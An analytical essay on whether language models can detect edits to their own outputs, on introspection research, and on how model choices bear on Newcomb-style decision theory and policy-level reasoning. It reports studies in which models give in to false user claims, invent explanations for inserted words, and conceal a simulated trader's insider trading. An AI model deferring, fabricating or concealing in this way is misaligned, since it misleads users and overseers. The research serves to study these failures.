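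*Who Flips?* (2026) tested the effect of authorship directly by showing seven models the same argument against an answer, either without a source or with a statement that the model had produced it in an earlier session. Every model changed its answer more often when told the argument was its own, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. It is reasonable for a model to give an earlier session some weight, since on a hard question it amounts to a second attempt. But an argument from an unknown source might come from someone who knows more than the model, so it is hard to see why attributing it to the model should make it more persuasive. The effect also lets anyone who can write to a model strengthen an argument by claiming that the model wrote it.

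## Whether language models can tell their own outputs from replaced ones

If someone changes "supplier A" to "supplier C" in the purchasing assistant's turn, nothing in the text marks the change. The assistant might still notice that C is an odd choice given the price list, but so could any other reader. It could recognise its own output better than an outsider only if its activations held a trace of what it was about to write, much as the brain keeps a copy of its motor commands. Even people, who remember making their choices, often accept a replacement without comment.

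### Choice blindness in people

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to give them the other photograph instead. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap choice blindness. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went undetected at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment ended.

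Participants also gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, which can't have been why they chose the original face. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the explanations for swapped and real choices didn't differ significantly on measures such as certainty, specificity and emotionality.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* recounts that researchers have since found the effect with sounds, textures, tastes and smells. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* also lists consumer choices, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe earlier findings that people come to like the swapped-in option more within seconds of the choice.

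In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with answers written by AI systems. Developers train models on people's choices between two answers, so an unnoticed swap could end up in the training data. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. After some of their choices, a page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to explain the choice. For four of the 20 pairs, it showed the answer they had rejected. People failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

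One participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's name "morning star" by an association with the planet Venus. The page instead showed the rival answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% is strictly the rate at which people did not object. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that they had not chosen that answer. Nine people never wrote this but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, and some explanations fitted the original choice better than the text on the page. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also reports evidence from people's pupils that some of them detect a swap without mentioning it. Wu's participants may also have had weak preferences, since they agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time. Detection is more common where people hold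 strong views, and Wu cites rates of 33% to 50% for moral and political attitudes.

### Models told that they chose the other answer

Wu then had fifteen language models compare 200 pairs of answers and explain each choice. In the next turn, the user calmly told the model it had made the opposite choice, for example "Great, so you preferred Response A" when it had chosen B, and asked it to say more. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

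These models had an easier task than the human participants, which may partly explain why they seem to do far better. The participants couldn't look back at their choices, but each model's first answer was still in the conversation, so the model could detect the swap by reading it. Wu tested this by having the models answer the first question with only a letter. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate then rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that some models had been checking the user's claim against the reasons they had written.

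This is a reasonable account of DeepSeek-R1 but not of most of the models. Only four of the fifteen became significantly worse without their reasons, and six still detected nearly every swap. The bare letter was also still in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 could have seen that it had answered B. It may have noticed the conflict and gone along with the user anyway.

In another of Wu's conditions, the user described the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the thirteen models that Wu tested properly in this condition, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. This makes it more plausible that a model is just deferring to the user when it fails to correct a false account of its output.

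### Words replaced during writing

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, changed models' answers to simple factual questions, such as how many days are in a week, while the models were still writing. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. Each of 19 open-weight models completed 10,100 trials, which paired each of 100 questions with each of 101 replacements. These were 100 ordinary words and the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for a false memory that many people share.

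Cetoli first measured surprisal, which is −ln p for a token that the model gave probability p, so less probable tokens have higher surprisal. In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each replacement was higher than in an undisturbed answer to the same question, by 0.06 to 0.54. An increase of 0.54 means that the tokens the model wrote after a replacement were typically only 58% as probable as those in its undisturbed answer.

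Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Each model remarked that a word was out of place in between 1% and 46% of its replies. But the models said that one word had replaced another in fewer than 0.1% of replies overall, and no model did so in more than 1.3% of its replies. Three of the 19 models also judged the replies.

Models that commented on the out-of-place word usually gave a false explanation for it. Gemma 3 27B claimed to have written "scarf" to be playful. One Qwen model apologised for writing "rowboat", and another blamed "doormat" on a typo in the user's question. These explanations resemble the reasons people give for choosing a face they didn't actually choose.

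The gap between surprisal and the replies is weaker evidence of hidden self-monitoring than it seems, because an odd word makes the next words harder to predict whoever wrote it. Cetoli didn't test the same odd words in the user's text, so the rise in surprisal shows that the models processed the words as unusual, not that they recognised a change to their own output. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20B, also remarked on the odd word in only 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B did so in 46% with a smaller rise of 0.18.

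The 0.1% figure may understate what the models could detect. Nobody had told them that their words could be replaced, and in most text a typo is a more likely explanation for a wrong word. The software also kept replacing "the" when they wrote about the problem. One model wrote "Lantern is replaced with lantern" because it couldn't write "the".

Cetoli tested models that fit on a single graphics processor, some only in compressed form, and none is a frontier model. They ran with a standard template that may have left their reasoning modes off. Among these models, the larger ones were not clearly better at noticing the replacements.

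### Altered reasoning and inserted text

Telling a model that its text may have changed removes one of these difficulties. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* They altered the reasoning in half the trials and asked the models whether anyone had changed it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models generally did only modestly better than that, and often not significantly so, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. Without the warning, the models' accuracy was at chance.

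Napa and colleagues also had the models judge reasoning that another model had written, with and without alterations. If a model could draw on a memory of its own reasoning, or was especially good at recognizing its own style, it should have detected changes to its own text more often than changes to the other model's text. No model showed a significant difference.

The models did best at finding a single inserted step unrelated to the problem. When told that such a step was there, they located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions. They located a paraphrased or missing step less than 10% of the time. They also did not do well when the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the steps before it. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were spotting anomalies in reasoning, which any careful reader can do.

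Frontier models seem to do somewhat better. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they had written everything in their own turns. When inserted text argued against a preference that Claude Opus 4.5 held consistently, the model flagged 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared. It never flagged unaltered text. When asked the most helpful questions, it detected up to 95% of insertions in one setting.

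If a model raises no false alarms, a flag is strong evidence of tampering, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that an answer is unaltered. Suppose half of all answers contain inserted text and the model flags 35% of those. The probability that an unflagged answer was tampered with is still 0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 1), or about 39%.

Even these flags don't always depend on recognising authorship. In longer software tasks, some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed, and Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on stray formatting marks, and removing these changed the results substantially. Models also often returned to their usual answer without flagging the insertion. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while an unfamiliar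 preference mainly affected whether it went back to its own answer. A purchasing assistant might therefore correct an inserted "C" to "A" only because A is better, without recognising that someone else wrote the C.

Models also sometimes claim text they didn't choose to write. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) found that ten open-weight models claimed to have intended the answers inserted into their outputs 25.3% of the time on average.

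### Matching an inserted word to earlier activations

All of these tests change the text, so a model can pass them by reading carefully. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) kept the text fixed and changed the model's activations instead. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

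Lindsey then changed Claude Opus 4.1's activations while it was processing the sentence, before the inserted answer, by adding a pattern that represented bread. He found this pattern by recording the model's activations when it was about to talk about bread and subtracting its average activations for other words. With the pattern added, the model called the inserted word an accident less often. When it said it had intended the word, it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

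He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and used two controls. In one, he added the pattern for a different word, to check whether any disturbance to the model would have the same effect. In the other, he added the matching pattern only after the inserted answer, during the question about whether the model had meant it. This didn't have a similar effect, so the pattern has to be there before the word appears.

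The experiment shows that the model's judgment depends partly on its own earlier activations. Someone who had only the conversation would give the same answer in both versions, because the words are identical. The result is the best evidence so far that a model has something like the brain's copy of a motor command.

But the model seems to check whether the word fits those activations, not who produced it. Lindsey supplied both the word and the matching pattern, and the model often claimed a word that it had never chosen. The opposite mistake seems possible too. If the sampler happens to pick a very improbable token, the model might disown it even though nobody interfered. (Whether the model had made any choice before the sampler picked is a separate question.)

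It is also unclear what the earlier activations represent. The model may store a prediction of its answer and later compare the answer with it. But Lindsey added the pattern while the model was reading the sentence, so he may have changed what the sentence suggested to the model. When asked about its answer, the model could then work out again which word the sentence suggests, and arrive at "bread". Lindsey describes these as two ends of a spectrum and doesn't claim to know where the model falls.

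The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable. In another experiment, he told Opus 4.1 that he might add a concept to its activations and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, it detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, though it never reported one when he had added nothing.

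### Clinging to an answer shown as one's own

Telling a model who wrote an answer can change how it treats that answer, whether or not it could have recognised the answer unaided. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then showed it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and "xx" covered the answer in the rest.

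The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer, and 13.1% of the time when it could. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed it. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points.

The model does not seem to keep its answers just by copying whatever is in front of it. Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes showed it a wrong answer as its own. It changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer, so it must have been reading the question again. They also repeated the latitude test but told the model that the visible answer came from another model. The bias toward keeping a visible answer disappeared, and the model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

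The extra confidence the model gets from seeing its first answer isn't justified. That answer came from the same model and the same question, so it contains little the model couldn't work out again. With the answer hidden and the advice blank, the model's confidence was almost exactly what an ideal reasoner's would be, but showing the answer pushed it too high.

The results suggest that the purchasing assistant could defend a replacement left in its turn as it would its own answer. If the ordering software changed "A" to "B" and both suppliers looked acceptable, the assistant might defend B more firmly than if a colleague had suggested it. People behave in much the same way when they come to like a face that was swapped for the one they chose. A clearly bad replacement would be easier to correct, as the wrong answers about even numbers were.

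A model that favors its own answers can still give too much weight to opposing advice. Gemma 3 12B gave such advice about two and a half times as much weight as it should have when its first answer was hidden, and about twice as much when it was visible. Similarly, Wu found that models which rejected a false account of their choice changed that choice when a user pressed them to.

### Internal monitoring or ordinary inference

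Lindsey sets four conditions for calling a model's report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the internal state it describes. The state's influence on the report must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. Lindsey says he hasn't directly demonstrated this fourth condition.

Most experiments on replaced outputs can't rule out that the models detect the replacement by reading the text. The models in Wu's main test could reread their answers, and those that Napa and colleagues tested could look for faulty reasoning. Only experiments that alter activations without changing the words avoid this problem, and much of the criticism in 2026 concerns what those experiments show.

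In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that reads nine sentences can identify the one where they disturbed its activations. They also trained a linear probe to identify that sentence from the activations just before the model answered. With one setting, the probe was right 98.3% of the time early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, when the model itself was still at chance (11.1%). By the end of the base model's training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

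The probe did better than chance even on untrained networks with random weights. A disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model could report it without any general ability to inspect its own processing. The finished model's performance was also fragile, with accuracy falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers disturbed a different layer.

Rubin and colleagues list other reasons for caution. Hahami and colleagues (2025) found that disturbing a model's activations can make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which could be mistaken for detection. Lindsey had checked for this with unrelated questions and found no such increase in Opus 4.1, so the bias may depend on the model or the method. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content. Singh and colleagues (2026) showed that models can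 solve some introspection tasks by using cues in the input or by noticing that something is unusual. Tang and colleagues (2026) showed that an accurate report can rely on a signal that merely accompanies the one the model is describing.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) present evidence in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* that some of a language model's accurate reports about its behaviour have the same internal cause as the behaviour itself. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences over five features, such as a washing machine's noise and price. In separate conversations, they asked the model how much each character cared about each feature. The model couldn't reread its choices in these conversations, and nobody had trained it to describe them.

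Partway through training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its descriptions had a correlation of only 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models, in which one model described its preferences accurately and the other did not, and measured which internal components mattered for choosing and which for describing. The overlap between the two sets of components, on a scale where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones.

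This makes it hard to argue that every correct self-report is guesswork or text matching. But the self-reports in this experiment were about lasting preferences that the models had learned in training. Atkinson and colleagues didn't study whether a model can recognise that someone has replaced a particular output, which requires a record of one moment in one conversation.

The critics' strongest point is that success on a narrow task doesn't show that a model can explain its reasoning in general. This matters less for detecting replaced outputs, where a shallow mechanism that compares the word in the assistant's turn with what it had been about to write would be enough. Lindsey's experiment suggests that some models make roughly this comparison. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that frontier models sometimes act on something similar, though stray cues may explain part of their success.

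The purchasing assistant can't make the comparison reliably, and someone with access to its activations can fool it. An operator who replaces the assistant's order should therefore record this in the conversation. The operator should also record who made the change, because what the assistant can learn from it depends on what that person knew.

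## How a language model's choices differ from a person's

Asking whether a model can recognise its own choice assumes that it chose before the words appeared. This seems safe to assume of people, since someone told to think of a number can settle on 7, say nothing for ten minutes and then report it. A language model's answer depends on which tokens are sampled, so it is less clear when the model has made a choice.

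### Choices that don't exist until the model reports them

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed each model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly, and wrote its reply for it: "DONE". When he later asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

The models can't have been reporting earlier choices. Every run that reaches "DONE" contains the same text, and the text determines the state of the network. If one run then answers 3 and another answers 7, the two runs were identical until the sampler picked the answer.

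The models could stick to a secret choice when the text contained one. When the instructions gave option 8 as the secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9% when asked. Shkolnikov also let the sampler pick an option and left the pick in the text, and the model's later preference matched it in about 99% of cases.

The models' explanations also followed the text. After the sampler had picked an option, the model gave a reason for choosing it, although that reason can't have affected the pick. When the instructions supplied both a choice and a reason for it (that the option was even-numbered), the models repeated that reason.

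Luo and colleagues (2026) asked models about a secret concept at several points in a guessing game and took the changing answers as a sign that the models' beliefs were drifting. But Shkolnikov got similar changes when no secret existed and the models therefore had no fixed belief that could drift. There were almost no changes when the instructions contained a secret.

These models could not reason before replying. A model with a private scratchpad could write "7" there, and the choice would exist before anyone asked about it. A model can also have a strong leaning without writing anything. If the network gives "A" a probability of 0.999, nearly every run will name A, and it is reasonable to say the answer is already settled. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" concerned a leaning of this kind. But every run that starts from the same text has the same leaning, so without writing something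 down, one run can't have made a choice that an identical run hasn't.

The sampler can also pick one answer when the network gives another a higher probability. In another experiment, Shkolnikov gave the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. His sampler settings excluded improbable tokens, so a false answer was possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

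If the purchasing assistant's network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, the assistant names B in one run in five without having judged B to be better. CDT and EDT rank acts and assume that the agent performs the act it ranks highest. Policy-based theories fit this case more easily, because a policy can assign a probability to each output. The assistant's policy has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, which is less than the 10 it would get by always naming A.

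It is harder to test how far people make their choices while stating them, because nobody can return a person to the moment before she spoke and let her speak again. A diner who tells a friend what she is having may have decided a minute ago or may be deciding as she answers, and the friend can't tell which. In choice blindness experiments, people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, as the models did, but those people had made an earlier choice. Two people who hear the same instruction can also be in different states before either speaks, so one may have thought of 3 and the other of 7.

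### Predicting a model by running it

Anyone with access to a model can rerun it from an earlier point. One run predicts the output with certainty only if the sampler always takes the most probable token and the hardware introduces no variation. If the model answers A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, one independently sampled copy matches the original with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A predictor who runs many copies and forecasts the more common answer is right 80% of the time. Nobody can do better without knowing which random numbers the sampler will use.

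A model could also try to predict its own answers. The same network produces the prediction, but the question asking for it changes the input. A model asked "Which supplier would you name?" is therefore in a different state from one placing an order, and may give a different answer. Training can bring a model's predictions closer to its actual answers, as it did for the models that Atkinson and colleagues trained to choose products.

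Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested a harder form of self-prediction in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They showed a model another model's answers and explanations on a set of questions and asked how similar the two models were. The model couldn't see its own answers, so it had to judge what it would have said. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, the models rated themselves as much more similar to each other than their answers were.

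The explanations may be part of the reason. When the models saw only the other model's answers, their similarity ratings fell. A model may recognise a familiar way of reasoning and overlook that it leads to a different answer. This is weak evidence about self-prediction in general, because a model can judge that two styles of reasoning are alike without predicting any particular answer.

### Models' answers to Newcomb-like questions

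Newcomb's problem is practically relevant to a language model because someone could realistically predict the model's choice by running it beforehand. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions that tests how models reason about such cases. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *DTBench*, has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no agreed answer.

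According to the forum post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the 2024 study found that models which did better on the questions with correct answers were more likely to take one box, as were models with higher scores on general tests of ability. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found a similar trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, where more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT.

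Newer models rarely get the theory wrong. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 98% on the questions that have correct answers. These questions can therefore no longer show much difference between the best models, but the attitude questions still can.

The link between ability and EDT doesn't show that EDT is right. Models learn from text that people wrote, and the people who write most about these problems online may favour one box. Some attitude questions also measure views other than a preference for CDT or EDT. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that model's evaluation, describes a question in which an assistant notices that a user's program will train an AI agent to act more in line with CDT than with EDT. The model has to decide whether the assistant must warn the user. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all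 four times, which counts as a CDT answer, but someone who prefers EDT could also think that a warning isn't obligatory.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. All seven took one box. Surveys of the general public, by contrast, tend to find a nearly even split, and in one survey of philosophers about 31% took both boxes, 21% took one and 47% gave some other answer. According to the post, the wording of its questions may have influenced the models, and a proper test would need thousands of runs.

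The same post then changed the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, EDT now favours taking both boxes:

One box: 0.99 × 1,001 + 0.01 × 0 = 990.99

Two boxes: 0.01 × 2,001 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,010.01

Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok did the same calculation as DeepSeek and still took one box. EDT recommends two boxes at 99% accuracy, so Grok was going against EDT, though the post suggests it was more principled. Grok's answer makes sense if the predictor is perfect, because one-boxers then get $1,001 and two-boxers get $1,000. Otherwise, Grok may have learned that one box is the right answer to this puzzle without applying any theory that supports it.

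The six models that answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke, as CDT and functional decision theory recommend. They also one-boxed, so their choices fit functional decision theory better than standard EDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that two later models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each named functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 samples when asked which decision theory is correct.

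That post's main experiment shows that training can change such views. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6 on a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies with the same weights and prompt. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. The experimenters collected 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15. Training then reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

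Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so its average payoff is (7 − 8) ÷ 15, or about −0.07. A defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, so it averages 16 ÷ 15, or about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, and it does so in every group that contains both kinds of answer. But if p is the probability that the model cooperates, its expected payoff against an independent copy is

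p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (−1) + (1 − p)p × 2 = p

The best policy is therefore to cooperate every time. The training led to defection because it compared each answer with the others while holding them fixed, which is how CDT evaluates an act. A method that compared the total rewards of whole policies, as evolution strategies do, would have favoured cooperation.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, while 2 changed in the other direction. Kimi's new answers also depended on the wording of the question. Before training, it never called cooperating with a copy irrational in 20 attempts, and afterwards it did so 18 times. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, a forum where policy-based theories are popular, recommends irrational behaviour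 in the same problem, Kimi said no all 20 times both before and after training. The post stresses that the setting was very simple and that ordinary training may have a much weaker effect.

### Cooperation between similar models

Kundu and colleagues tested whether models act on the kind of reasoning these questions are about. They had nine models play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. They told each model to maximise its own points and said that the other player's decision-making was X% similar to its own. They varied X from 0 to 100 and took ten samples at each level.

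We can treat the score as the probability b that one player makes the same change as the other. If both players would otherwise defect, a player who switches to cooperation gets 2 points with probability b and 0 otherwise. Defecting would get her 1, so she should cooperate when b is above one half. If cooperating gives the other player 3 extra points, mutual cooperation is worth 5 and the threshold falls to one fifth.

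Six of the nine models behaved roughly like this. They always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. When the benefits of cooperation were larger, models generally began to cooperate at lower similarity scores, as the calculation predicts. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to earn points for themselves and seldom mentioned the total for both players.

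The other three models differed from these and from one another. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker, as CDT does. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at 80% similarity, but in none at 100% similarity. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, chose more or less at random at every level.

When Kundu and colleagues told five models that their similarity score came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised that it was meaningless. Even these two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Three models also cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues compare this to an experiment by Burger and colleagues (2004), in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

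A similarity score based on real behaviour can also mislead. Kundu and colleagues usually measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answers. But two players who each defect 90% of the time, independently of each other, make the same choice in 82% of games (0.9² + 0.1²), even though one cooperating is no evidence that the other will. EDT's recommendation depends on how much more likely the other player is to cooperate when you do, which an agreement rate doesn't measure.

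The purchasing assistant should therefore give little weight to a message that another company's assistant is "90% similar" until it knows what the figure measures. A message that both companies run the same model on the same input is more informative. Kundu and colleagues think this sort of reasoning suits AI systems better than people, because two people never share a brain but two AI agents may use the same model to decide.

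### One policy for many users

A person usually answers one person at a time and remembers some of the other exchanges. A language model may answer the same message from thousands of people at once, and no run has access to what the others have said. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how the company's general-access models should behave, advises the model to treat a response as a policy by considering everyone who might plausibly send the message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them.

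Choosing a policy for everyone who sends the same message often leads to the same answer as judging one case. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model how to open a common type of lock, and 990 of them have lost their keys while 10 are burglars. Answering does 1 unit of good for each person who has lost a key and 50 units of harm for each burglar. As a policy, answering is worth 990 − 10 × 50 = 490. For a single sender whose purpose is unknown, it is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49 on average, which is the policy's value divided by 1,000. If each burglary does 200 units of harm, both values are negative, and the model should refuse under either method.

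The two methods agree here because each person's result depends only on the answer that person receives. Imagining all the senders still helps because a model that considers only the typical sender would answer even when a burglary costs 200. That is a mistake about probabilities, and judging the single case carefully would also correct it.

The methods can disagree when the runs affect one another's results. Suppose a model should keep a password secret and reveals it in 1% of its answers. Someone who can ask 500 times will get it at least once with probability

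1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993

Reducing the rate to 0.1% still leaves a 39% chance of a leak. A rate that looks safe in one conversation can therefore be far too high for a policy applied across many conversations.

This also changes what each run has reason to do. Suppose revealing the password saves the person asking a little time, a benefit of 1, and a leak does harm of 1,000 no matter how many people learn the password. If each of the other 499 runs reveals it 2% of the time, the chance that none of them does is about 0.00004. Revealing it once more therefore adds only 0.04 to the expected harm, less than the benefit of 1. Under CDT, which takes the other runs' choices as fixed, each run should reveal the password. But if all 500 runs reason this way, the total benefit is 500 and the harm is 1,000, while if they all refuse, both are zero. Under policy-based theories, each run should refuse, and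 the same is true under EDT if each run's decision is good evidence about the others.

Runs can also compete for something scarce. Suppose 100 companies use the same purchasing assistant on the same day, and supplier A can fill only 40 orders. An order from A is worth 10 if A fills it and 0 if not. Supplier B can fill any number of orders, each worth 6. If every run names A, the orders are worth 400 in total, and if every run names B, they are worth 600. If each run names A with probability 0.4, they are worth about 740 on average. The best policy is to randomise, provided the runs use different random numbers.

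A run that judges only its own order would name A more often than that. If the other runs name A with probability p, and p is above 0.4, A fills about 0.4 ÷ p of the orders it receives. Naming A is then worth 4 ÷ p, which is more than 6 until p reaches two-thirds. At that point the orders are worth about 600 in total, and the companies have gained nothing from A's better offer.

As with Newcomb's problem, a developer who accepts causal decision theory still has a causal reason to choose the policy with the best total across runs, even if they don't believe that today's run controls the others. Anthropic is in a position to make this kind of choice. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says the constitution has to be useful for training as well as a statement of ideals. If that training succeeds, the model will follow the better policy whatever its own decision theory recommends.

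### Whether the differences are only of degree

One could object that people have all these features too. Friends and shops predict people's choices quite well, and a questionnaire might be enough to build a fairly accurate Newcomb predictor. People act from dispositions that affect many others. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for every sore throat contributes to resistance in other patients, and a judge's ruling influences later cases. In choice blindness experiments, people also confidently give reasons for choices they didn't make. On this view, a language model differs from a person only in being more predictable, more often consulted and perhaps less accurate about itself.

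The objection is convincing for self-reports and policies. A person's false explanation is no better evidence of their real reason than a model's is, and a clerk who answers 500 callers should think about what happens if she gives 1% of them a password. Policies matter more for a model because it runs more times, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

Shkolnikov suggests that another difference may be whether the agent's goals are its own. He compares a model that follows a deceptive prompt to a person who reads out someone else's misleading script. He also had his two models play an automated trader that had traded on inside information, and asked whether the trader had received the information before the public did. Giving the trader the goal of maximising returns made the models more inclined to conceal that it had. The effect was smaller, but still present, when concealment would lose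 the trader its profits.

The models may therefore have been acting as such a trader typically would, instead of working out what served the trader's goal. This would matter for every decision theory, because they all assume that an agent has goals and chooses what serves them. But the comparison was exploratory, and checks of whether the models understood the payoffs fell below the required standard. People also take on goals from employers, and an anxious employee may keep quiet when honesty would serve the company better. The purchasing assistant avoids this problem only because its goal is part of the example.

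A language model can be re-run exactly, and this difference from a person is harder to describe as a matter of degree. A person who is 99% predictable still knows that she is the one choosing, unless she thinks the predictor has simulated her in full. But a model may be the predictor's copy, with nothing in its input to show this, even if random sampling makes it only 80% predictable. People could have the same reason for doubt if someone learned to copy brains, but for now only models do.

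One argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem is that the agent may be the predictor's simulation. This argument depends on the predictor re-running the agent to make its prediction. The argument from evidential decision theory relies only on the predictor's track record, so it applies to both people and models. The policy-based argument is clearest when the predictor ran the same program as the agent, so it is easier to apply to a model than to a person.

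EDT's advice in the copy case depends on how the model samples. If the model knows its own probabilities and both runs sample independently, today's output is no evidence about last night's. The policy still matters, because the same probabilities governed both runs.

The advice to choose a response as a policy depends on having many runs or users whose results interact. The advice about overrides applies to people as well, because it doesn't depend on any of these differences. A person whose assistant rewrites half her emails should consider which ones are rewritten, just as the purchasing assistant should consider which orders its supervisor changes.
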